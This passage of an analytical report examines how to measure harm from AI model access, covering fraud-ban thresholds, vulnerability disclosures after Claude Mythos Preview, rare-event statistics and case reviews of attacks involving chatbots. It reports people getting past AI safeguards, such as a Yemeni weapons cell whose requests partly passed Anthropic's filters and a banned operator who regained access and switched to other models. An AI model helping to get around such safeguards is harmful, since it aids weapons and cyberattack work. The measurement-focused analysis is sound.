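AI companies could run better studies than outsiders because they decide who gets access and can see how people use their models. But not every staged rollout helps measure harm. Anthropic gave its Mythos-class models only to selected partners from April and released Fable 5 to the public in June (Fortune, 2026). In September, it again limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Since the company chose these partners for being trustworthy, few if any are criminals. Comparing them with other organizations could therefore show how much the model helps defenders, but not how much it helps offenders.

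A waiting list for the general public would be more useful. If a company admits people in random order, the rollout is an experiment in access to one model, with those still waiting as a fair comparison group. If it admits people in the order they signed up, the first users are probably keener than the rest, so a researcher could instead compare people who signed up just before and just after the cutoff for the first batch. Either way, people can use a rival's model while they wait, so the comparison again measures the effect of access to one more model.

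Enforcement thresholds allow a similar comparison, called a regression discontinuity. Suppose a company scores accounts from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud and bans every account that scores 90 or more. Accounts that score 89 and 90 are probably very similar, apart from the ban. If victims later report 6 percent of owners whose accounts scored just below the threshold and 4 percent of those whose accounts scored just above it, the ban seems to have prevented reports against 2 in every 100 owners. The comparison fails if offenders learn how the score works and keep their scores at 89, or if the company also warns everyone who scores above 85, which changes how the comparison group behaves.

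It also requires many accounts. Detecting a fall from 6 to 4 percent would take about 1,900 accounts close to the threshold on each side. Anthropic's analysis of a year of malicious cyber activity covered only 832 banned accounts, at every level of risk. The result would apply only to borderline accounts, whose owners may be quite unlike the organized groups that do the most harm. Many banned users will open a new account or move to another service, so the first stage has to measure their total use of models, not just their use of the closed account.

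A company cannot ethically leave known fraudsters active as a comparison group, but it could use delays that already exist. If investigators have more flagged accounts than they can review in a week, the company could randomize the order in which they review the less urgent ones. Some accounts would stay open a few days longer than others, as they would anyway, and a researcher could compare the harm from the two groups during those days. Urgent cases would still go first, so the study would not cover them.

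The outcome is the hardest part to measure, because the AI company has records of conversations but not of victims' losses. A researcher would have to match accounts with police reports, bank records or the cryptocurrency wallets that victims paid. Companies have legal and commercial reasons not to share customers' data, and police forces have similar reasons not to share victims' names. Both could send coded identifiers to an independent body, which would match them and release only totals. But a fraudster may use one email address for ChatGPT and another with his victims, and missed matches would make the harm look smaller than it is.

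Retention rules limit how long researchers have to match conversations to reported harms. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' Fable 5 data, mainly to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. An investment scam can take longer than that to unfold, and the victim may wait weeks more before calling the police. By then the conversations could be gone, unless the company had recorded which accounts it flagged and why. Business users may be even harder to study because, according to Axios, Anthropic introduced new privacy safeguards for them in September. Anthropic also adjusted its safety interventions in the same release, so a researcher would need a dated log of every threshold change to know which rule applied to each account.

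## Vulnerability and attack records before and after Claude Mythos Preview

One change in access in 2026 did coincide with a large increase in publicly recorded software flaws, but it gave a model to defenders rather than attackers. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. It shared the model with selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. By October, almost four times as many new flaws were being disclosed each month as in January. It is much less clear whether attacks or losses also rose, because a different record covers each step between a flaw and the harm it causes.

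### From a flaw to a loss

Suppose a program that hospitals use has a flaw that lets an outsider take control of a computer. If someone discovers the flaw and tells the program's maker, the maker usually fixes it, and a CVE record (a public entry for one known software vulnerability) discloses it. Attackers may exploit the flaw, meaning use it against a real system, before or after the fix and disclosure. They may then break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom.

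| Step | Main public records | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Tallies by AI companies and researchers | Flaws that attackers find and keep secret |
| Disclosure | The CVE list | Flaws still waiting for a fix or a record |
| Exploitation | Lists of exploited flaws, such as the one kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Intrusion | Reports by national agencies and security companies | Victims who kept quiet |
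| Loss | Complaints to the FBI, cryptocurrency thefts | Most lost work and repair costs |

An increase at one step often doesn't lead to an increase at the next. Attackers have no use for most software flaws. Cisco Talos (2026), a security research group, found that a standard forecasting system gave 95 percent of about 3,700 flaws with the highest severity rating less than a 5 percent chance of exploitation. Many intrusions also don't require a software flaw. According to the security company Rapid7, attackers got in through valid accounts that lacked a second login step in 43.9 percent of incidents in 2025.

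When defenders find the flaws, the number of disclosures can rise while harm falls. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and attackers would find and exploit 20 of them in the next year. A defender with a good model finds and fixes 200, roughly at random. The CVE list grows by 200, and the fixes cover about 4 of the 20 flaws attackers would have exploited, leaving 16. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and some customers install it late. If attackers exploit 6 of the 200 fixed flaws against those customers, the number of exploited flaws is 22 instead of 20. Harm may still fall, because those 6 work only against customers who have not installed the fix.

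### Defenders got the model first

Daily Cybersecurity & Technology Brief's *Day 001* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model, began with around 50 partners and added about 150 organizations in June, including power, water and healthcare operators. Anthropic said the model had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22.

Attackers had no legitimate way to use Mythos Preview, so attack records from that spring cannot show what attackers would do with it or what effect giving it to everyone would have. A change in those records could reflect how defenders used the model, or how attackers used the weaker models they already had.

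The gap in access narrowed within months. Fable 5, the public model withdrawn in June, had safeguards against misuse, but the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out in August. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of models' ability to find and fix flaws, cites a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on browser software in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Attackers have therefore had access to a comparable model without a company's supervision since about August, not April.

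### The surge in disclosed flaws

*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos*, published by the research group Epoch AI on July 2, 2026, counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVE records from notable organizations in June. This was over 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the model's announcement. High- and critical-severity records score at least 7 on a standard scale from 0 to 10. Epoch AI limited the count to 21 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux, to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources.

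Issuers keep amending their scores, and Epoch AI later revised the earlier record from about 440 to about 490. June's total is now about 1,550, which lowers its multiple of the earlier record to a little over 3. July's total was about 2,500, or about five times the earlier record.

The jump was much smaller across all issuers. The monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that they published 4,125 severe records in June, 1.4 times the 2,926 they published in March. The notable organizations include at least four Glasswing partners (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon), so the surge was steepest in a group that included companies with early access.

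Lbath and colleagues found a similar contrast over a longer period. Issuers published 89,749 CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Records that vendors and software projects issued for their own products grew by a factor of 2.8, while records from third parties, such as independent researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew by a factor of 1.6. If we treat third parties as a comparison group, vendors issued 2.8/1.6 = 1.75 times as many records as they otherwise would have. Earlier trends support this estimate, because third parties' records had been growing faster than vendors' since 2022. But third parties could use other models, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of Mythos Preview, and it would miss any increase from models that both groups shared.

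Few records name the tool that found the flaw. Records crediting an AI system rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 between January and October 2026, which accounts for about 4 percent of the growth in all records. The true share is surely higher, since fewer than half of the 2026 records name any finder, but nobody knows by how much.

### Other reasons for the surge

People may just have searched harder for software flaws because the announcement drew attention to them. Lbath and colleagues found 2.6 times as many credited finders as a year earlier, and newcomers received 70 percent of the credits. Cheap models probably brought in many of the newcomers, but some may have come because of the publicity and used older tools. Epoch AI acknowledges that greater interest may explain part of the spike.

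April 7, the date of the announcement, is also a poor starting point for an interrupted time series. Partners were using Mythos Preview before then, and total records had already risen from 4,275 in January to 5,923 in March. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 and began its own programme for trusted defenders on May 7. People who find a flaw commonly give the vendor 90 days to fix it before they publish it, so a discovery from April might not appear in the records until July. A regression with a break on April 7 would therefore attribute OpenAI's contribution to Mythos Preview and miss some of the contribution Mythos Preview did make.

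Changes in severity scoring can explain only part of the increase. Between June 2025 and June 2026, severe records tripled, from 1,359 to 4,125, but records of any severity also more than doubled, from 3,672 to 7,815. Lbath and colleagues found that the severe share rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in July to October 2026, and also rose within the same issuers and types of flaw. A change in who issues records therefore cannot be the only explanation, but the same issuers may now be scoring more harshly.

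Backlogs and changes in issuing policy also affect the number of new CVE records, because records are dated by publication rather than discovery. Linux began issuing its own records in February 2024 and soon added thousands for old bug fixes. Six issuers accounted for two thirds of the growth in 2026, including VulnCheck, a security company that says it deliberately expanded its issuing.

A backlog can also keep discoveries out of the CVE records. VulnCheck's Garrity counted 27 released patches for 1,611 AI findings as of July 21. By early November, maintainers had fixed 25 percent of the reports that an outside firm had reviewed for Anthropic and 5 percent of those Anthropic had sent directly. The number of CVE records could therefore keep rising for months even if nobody found another flaw.

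### How many of the new flaws attackers used

Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* reports 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than in the previous six months. That rise is well within ordinary variation, and CVE records grew by 45 percent. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of disclosure, almost the same as in earlier periods (196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025). Google's yearly count of exploited zero-days, which are flaws attacked before the vendor knows of them, fell from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024 and then rose part of the way back in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*.

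Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. He considers this close to the overall rate of 1.4 percent and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

The two rates measure different things. The 1.4 percent is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, divided by the number of new CVE records. In the full version of the analysis, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 55 of the 495 exploited flaws were more than four years old. Only about 190 were attacked before disclosure or within a month of it, which is about 0.5 percent of new records. AI-found flaws might therefore attract attackers more than similar flaws do. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of AI-discovered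 flaws let an attacker run code remotely, which would give attackers a reason to prefer them. But the rate for AI-found flaws is based on only 14 cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.2 percent, and the AI-found flaws had been public for varying lengths of time.

The 1.3 percent covers flaws that somebody found with AI and then disclosed, so it doesn't measure attackers' use of models either. If an attacker finds a flaw with a model and keeps it secret, the eventual CVE record will probably credit the defender who noticed the attack. An attacker can also exploit an AI-found flaw without using AI.

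### The speed of attacks

Lbath and colleagues measured how long CISA took to list a flaw as exploited after its CVE record appeared. Among flaws listed within 90 days, the median was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Garrity, by contrast, found that the median time from disclosure to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026.

These medians differ so much mainly because Garrity includes old flaws. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws at 1, 3, 10, 80, 400, 900 and 2,000 days after disclosure. The median is 80 days, but it is 6.5 days if we count only the flaws exploited within 90 days. If nobody reports the 900-day and 2,000-day cases, the median drops from 80 days to 10, even though no attack happened sooner. Garrity's median could have fallen in the same way.

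The 90-day limit also excludes the long delays that a better tool for attackers might shorten. The median doesn't measure volume, so it would not change if attackers exploited twice as many flaws at the same speed.

The series also ends with flaws disclosed by mid-July, because the researchers required at least 104 days of follow-up. This was sensible, since only the quickest attacks on very recent flaws have had time to appear. But as a result, every flaw in the series became public before GLM-5.3 came out.

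Rapid7 reported that the median time to CISA listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025 for newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of at least 7. The number of these flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146. Mythos Preview can't have caused either change, because both years came before it. The 8.5-day median is outside the range that Lbath and colleagues found for every year, probably because of the severity cutoff and the 90-day limit. The drop in the median may be partly an artefact if the 2025 flaws had less time to reach the list than the 2024 flaws.

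### Why the counts of attacks disagree

Two other counts rose sharply. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) recorded 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. A third count rose less. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* describes a Beazley Security report in which exploited flaws on CISA's list rose by 10 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, while disclosures rose by 36 percent.

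| Source | What it counts | Periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | New severe flaws with confirmed exploitation | 2024 to 2025 | +105% |
| Google's researchers | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period | 2025 to January–August 2026 | +67% a month |
| Garrity | Flaws of any age newly known to be exploited | Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | +10% |
| Beazley Security | Exploited flaws on CISA's list | First to second quarter of 2026 | +10% |
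| TRM Labs | Cryptocurrency hacks | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | +142% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. The doubling Rapid7 reported would have raised the baseline for the 2026 comparisons, so exploitation could have doubled in 2025 and grown by 10 percent afterwards.

The lists also have different rules. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on these machines. Changes in recording can also create an apparent trend in exploitation. Garrity links much of the growth since 2024 to companies that began assigning many more CVE records to flaws in WordPress plugins. Attackers may have exploited such plugins just as often before, but flaws without a CVE record were not listed.

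These differences do not fully explain why Google's and VulnCheck's figures disagree. Google's figure for flaws attacked soon after disclosure rose by two thirds, while VulnCheck's stayed flat. Attacks may have increased in July and August, which only Google's count covers, or the increase may have been in the kinds of software that Google watches most closely. Monthly counts from both lists would help distinguish these explanations.

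Many cryptocurrency hacks exploit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Flaws in these programs seldom get CVE records, so hacks could double without appearing on CISA's list. Attackers' access to language models is also likely to have an early effect on smart contracts, since anyone can read the code and an attacker who finds a flaw can take the money at once. TRM Labs says that attacks on code account for much of the increase in hacks and that language models are making them easier. But it does not measure how many of the 201 hacks involved a model, and half of the period came before Mythos Preview. The count could also have risen because there were more contracts to attack or because TRM Labs got better at detecting hacks.

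The number of hacks is a poor guide to losses, because eight hacks, about 4 percent of them, took 75 percent of the money. North Korean groups stole about $600 million, or 61 percent of the total, nearly all of it in two April thefts that relied on deceiving people. Total losses were therefore about $980 million, and the 193 hacks outside those eight took roughly $245 million. Preventing half of those smaller hacks would have reduced losses by only about 12 percent.

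### Delayed attacks and faster fixes

Attackers may not have exploited the new flaws yet. Halfway through 2026, 46 percent of the exploited flaws that Cisco Talos was tracking dated from 2025 or earlier. In VulnCheck's data, 61 percent of newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a month. Flaws disclosed during the summer surge could lead to a wave of attacks in 2027, even if exploitation looked steady at first.

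Faster fixes could also have held attacks down while attackers became more capable, but there is little general evidence that fixes got faster. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, Lbath and colleagues found a median time to fix of between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Chrome's time to fix fell somewhat, from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026. But vendors can remove more flaws without fixing each one sooner, and three vendors shipped many times more fixes than before. Lbath and colleagues conclude that either defenders have absorbed the extra findings or attackers do not yet use models at scale, and that the records are not enough to tell which.

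### Attacks in autumn 2026

Reports of AI-assisted attacks became more frequent after August. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining software built for authorized security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, four of which succeeded (The Hacker News, 2026, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*). Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found a system that exploited already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

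The timing fits the arrival of a strong open-weight model in August, but these reports mostly show that attackers used AI tools, not that the tools increased harm. The British agency said attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and the tools gave them no capability they would otherwise lack. If so, any added harm would come from more or faster attempts. The Swiss success rate of four in five probably overstates the rate for attacks in general, because investigators are more likely to examine a breach than a failed attempt.

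The best clue to attackers' access comes from Artex, which the British agency named as the most prominent framework. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after GitHub removed the software. The researchers counted internet addresses, so one user who changes address may count several times, and some users may be legitimate testers. Still, the removal clearly did not end access, so a researcher could not use it as a natural experiment in withdrawing the tool.

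### What an effect of attackers' access would look like

No single record can separate attackers' gains from defenders', but the two should produce different patterns across the chain.

| Record | If mainly defenders gain | If attackers gain more |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records | Rise, especially from vendors with early access | May rise as well, so uninformative |
| Flaws exploited before disclosure | Fall | Rise, if attackers find flaws with models |
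| Flaws exploited within a month of disclosure | Change little | Rise, if attackers build attacks from published fixes |
| Intrusions through flaws, relative to those through stolen passwords | Fall | Rise |
| Losses from such intrusions | Fall | Rise, especially where customers update slowly |

Attackers' measured use of models should also rise first, followed by exploitation, intrusions and losses, in that order. The main break should come after August rather than in April. Harm should be greater for software whose makers never had early access to Mythos Preview. The comparison with stolen passwords would understate the effect if models also help attackers steal passwords.

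The records so far are mixed. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in early 2026, as we would expect if defenders were finding flaws first. But Google's count suggests that attackers are exploiting more newly disclosed flaws. Google's researchers attribute this to the rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days, and they think attackers may be using models to study published fixes.

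Cryptocurrency hacks could provide the earliest test, because thefts from smart contracts are visible within hours. A researcher could compare monthly thefts through flawed code with monthly thefts through stolen keys, before and after August. Testing ordinary software will take longer, because under the 104-day rule that Lbath and colleagues used, flaws disclosed at the end of October will not enter the analysis until mid-February 2027.

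## Weapons attempts and other events too rare for trend comparisons

More months of data will help researchers study software attacks, which number in the hundreds each year. The extra data will help much less with bombings, attempts to make biological weapons, and other attacks that happen a few times a year or not at all. With so few events, even a large effect of model access can be hard to tell apart from chance variation.

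### What a small count can detect

Suppose a country normally expects two attempted attacks of some kind each year. If attempts occur independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

and λ is the expected number. When λ is 2, five or more attempts occur in 5.3 percent of years, which is slightly too often for a test at the 5 percent level. A researcher therefore needs at least six attempts in a year, which would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time, to conclude that the rate has risen.

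Now suppose model access doubles the rate to four a year. The chance of six or more attempts is only 21 percent, so a one-year test would miss the doubling about four times in five. Over five years, the expected number of attempts is 10 without access and 20 with it. The threshold rises to 16, and the test would detect the doubling 84 percent of the time.

| True rise in the rate | Chance of detecting it in one year | Chance of detecting it in five years |
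|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 16% |
| 50% | 8% | 43% |
| 100% | 21% | 84% |
| 200% | 55% | over 99% |

Real studies would be less likely to detect an increase, because these figures assume that the researcher knows the old rate exactly. If the researcher has to estimate it from about 10 attempts in the previous five years, the chance of detecting a doubling over the next five falls from 84 percent to about half. Attempts also cluster, since one group may try three times and one attack may inspire another. Clustering makes high counts more common by chance, so the researcher needs an even higher count to conclude that the rate has risen. A comparison country doesn't solve the problem, because its count also varies by chance.

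A five-year study that began when ChatGPT came out would also not end until late 2027, and it would average the effects of the original ChatGPT with those of much more capable models.

### When nothing has happened

If a record contains no events, researchers can still calculate how high the true rate might be. With an expected λ events a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3, so the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

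Suppose nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in the four years since ChatGPT's release. The upper limit on the rate is then 3/4 of an attack per year. If the rate before ChatGPT was one attack a century, the record is compatible with a 75-fold increase.

Four years without an attack is weak evidence against a large increase in the rate. If models had raised the rate tenfold, from one attack a century to one a decade, the chance of four years without an attack would be 67 percent, compared with 96 percent at the old rate. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the old one a probability of 59 percent, up from 50 percent.

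The problem is worse when a single attack can cause very large losses. Suppose an attack that would kill a million people becomes twice as likely, rising from one a century to one every fifty years. The expected number of deaths rises by 10,000 a year, but four years would still pass without an attack 92 percent of the time. The average recorded loss over those years would then be zero, with or without access.

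### How likely it is that one attack needed the model

A researcher who can't estimate a trend can ask about a single attack. Given that the attacker used a model and the harm occurred, how likely is it that the harm would not have occurred without the model? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a formal definition of this quantity, the probability of necessity (PN):

PN = P(no harm without the model | the attacker used a model and harm occurred).

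When every successful crime involved a model, the attributable fraction given earlier reduces to 1 − 1/RR, which is also the formula for PN. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeed with a model and 20 of 100 succeed without one. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5, so PN is one third.

This formula depends on two assumptions. The first is no confounding, meaning that without models, the people who used them would have succeeded as often as the people who did not. If they were less skilled and only 10 of their 100 attempts would have succeeded without a model, then 20 of their 30 successes depended on one, and PN is 67 percent.

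The second assumption is monotonicity, meaning that a model never ruins an attempt that would have succeeded without it. This may be false, because chatbots sometimes give bad advice. In the extreme case, bad advice ruined all 20 attempts that would have succeeded anyway, and good advice made 30 others succeed. Every success then depended on the model, even though the relative risk is still 1.5. Without monotonicity, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on PN. As Tian and Pearl note, courts have often required a relative risk above 2 to hold someone responsible for a harm, because PN must then exceed 50 percent. The rule is conservative because PN can also exceed 50 percent at a lower relative risk.

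Attacks can also differ in how much damage they do, not just in whether they succeed. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to outcomes with ordered levels, such as no injuries, injuries, and deaths for a bombing. Its exact formula requires a further assumption that cannot be tested with data, and without that assumption it gives only bounds.

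Nobody has an estimate of the relative risk of bombings with and without chatbot access. Even a good estimate would be an average over many attackers, while a particular attacker may have been an expert or a beginner. To judge a single case, investigators have to look at its details.

### Reviewing a case

A case review can work through five questions:

1. What did the person ask the model, and when?
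2. What did they already know?
3. What could they have learned from other sources, including other people?
4. Did they use the model's answer?
5. Would the outcome have been different without it?

The last question requires a definite outcome, such as whether the attack happened at all, whether it happened that month, or how many people it injured. It also helps if several reviewers each give a range of probabilities before they confer, because their disagreement shows how much their answers depend on judgement.

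On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). Tom's Hardware reported that he asked these questions over one hour in the days before the attack. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, cited "clear evidence" that ChatGPT helped Livelsberger plan it (ABC News, *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack*, 2025). McMahill also called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (MPR News, 2025).

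These statements are good evidence on the first question but weak evidence on the others. Livelsberger served in the US Army's special forces and had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he probably knew more about weapons than most people. He could have used a search engine to find out whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Tom's Hardware described some of ChatGPT's answers as crucial to the planning, but crucial information can still be easy to get elsewhere. The attack would probably have happened without ChatGPT, though perhaps later or in a different form.

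It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT changed the amount of damage. The explosion slightly injured seven people and barely damaged the hotel. McMahill first said that Livelsberger had probably planned something more destructive (Fortune, 2025), but officials later said his writings showed that he did not intend to kill anyone else (Police1). The attack largely succeeded if he wanted a spectacle, but it failed if he wanted to destroy the hotel entrance, in which case ChatGPT may even have given him poor advice.

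Less than five months later, on May 17, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Bartkus had asked an AI chatbot for information on producing powerful explosions, and investigators found the chat records. He did so in late January, three days before a man named Park came to stay with him. Prosecutors charged Park with supplying chemicals for the bomb. The following details come from the criminal complaint against Park and are allegations.

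Bartkus had other sources of help. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Park shipped him about 180 pounds of a chemical in January, stayed with him for two weeks, and paid for another 90 pounds shortly before the attack. The two men ran experiments in a garage. The Kyabram Free Press reported that investigators found handwritten explosive recipes at Park's home, including one similar to the recipe used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Park could therefore have supplied both the materials and the knowledge.

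It is also uncertain whether Bartkus used the chatbot's answer. According to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), investigators could not conclusively establish what the bomb contained, so they can't match it to the chat. Bartkus also kept working for almost four months between the chat and the attack. A reviewer would want to know what the chatbot told him and whether the garage experiments followed its advice. Without that information, any PN from near zero to well above one half is defensible.

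The most detailed weapons case of 2026 comes from a company report rather than court records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

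The evidence that the attackers relied on the model's work is much better here. But Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and this cell had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. The most obvious substitute for Claude was a team of programmers, so a reviewer would need to know how soon the cell could have hired one. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. PN applies only to harm that has occurred, so it is undefined for an attack by this cell. A review can instead estimate how many months of work Claude saved the cell.

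Anthropic describes "uplift" as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, which is the marginal contribution. But it acknowledges that it had a limited view of the Yemeni programme as a whole.

### Which cases become known

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research organization, has counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with one of the latest cases, in which police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI but have released few details, so outsiders cannot yet review the case.

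Like the FBI's count of AI complaints, a count of eleven plots involving AI does not show that AI increased the total. If half of all people the plotters' age use chatbots, about half of the plotters will have used one even if it never helps them. The count will also rise as police get used to looking for AI use.

Police usually recover chat logs from someone who has carried out an attack or come under suspicion. People who gave up because a chatbot refused to help, or because its advice didn't work, mostly remain unknown. Suppose 20 plotters use a model. Its help is essential to 5 of them, who all carry out attacks, and police recover all 5 logs. The other 15 learn nothing useful. Police catch 3 of them and recover their logs, and the other 12 give up without anyone noticing. Reviewers see 8 cases and find the model essential in 5 of them (63 percent), although it was essential to only 25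 percent of the plotters who used it.

The bias can also go the other way, because the people who get the most from models may be the best at hiding it, for example by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Interviews can reveal some of this hidden use without chat logs. Former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram described strong enthusiasm for AI within the group, according to The Decoder, though the researcher who interviewed them said the group's use of it remained conventional. But people who have left an armed group may misremember or exaggerate, and their accounts don't show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

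### Inquiries and blocked requests

Because attacks are rare, researchers can look for earlier signs, such as foiled attempts, suspicious purchases and requests for information. These are more common, so changes in them are easier to detect. If a country has 200 serious inquiries about a weapon each year, a one-year test would detect a 20 percent rise about 85 percent of the time. With two attacks a year, the same test would detect a 20 percent rise 4 percent of the time.

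Inquiries about weapons and actual attacks can change by different amounts. If people who used to consult a search engine now ask a chatbot, chatbot inquiries will rise even if no more people are interested in weapons. Chatbots may also attract curious people who would never attempt an attack. Suppose 2 of 200 inquirers used to attempt an attack, and chatbots bring in another 200 who are only curious. Inquiries would double while attempts stayed at two. It could also happen that the same 200 people ask but more of them get far enough to try. To use inquiries as a measure of harm, a researcher would need to know what share lead to attempts, which requires data on the attempts themselves.

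AI companies can count the requests they block, including those from people the police never notice. But like counts of banned accounts, this count depends on detection as well as on what users do, so it can change when a company adds filters, as Anthropic recently did for weapons development. Anthropic's filters also led one researcher working on a dangerous influenza virus to switch to older, weaker models. Anthropic estimated that those models gave limited help, mainly with clerical tasks in data analysis and study design.

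A blocked request also does not show that an attack was prevented, because the user may turn to another model or may not have intended harm. In another of Anthropic's cases, a platform served virologists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic blocked a request about research that could make a virus more dangerous, and later banned the accounts. The operator regained access within days and began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models. All five biological cases Anthropic presents involve working scientists, and it does not assert that any of them intended harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

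These reports are useful for learning what people try to do and how they get around restrictions. They can't show how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because a company doesn't know what a blocked user would have done with an answer or whether the user found one elsewhere.

### Trials of novices doing biology

Randomized trials can show whether models make people better at relevant tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety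 filters turned off. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent). The relative risk is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have made success far less likely or more than twice as likely. Although the trial was designed to produce successes, there were too few to narrow that range. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

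Other results suggested more benefit from model access. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement). People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

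Tasks on a computer gave a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the two trials also measured different things, and accuracy on a set of problems can quadruple even if hardly anyone completes a long project in which every step has to work.

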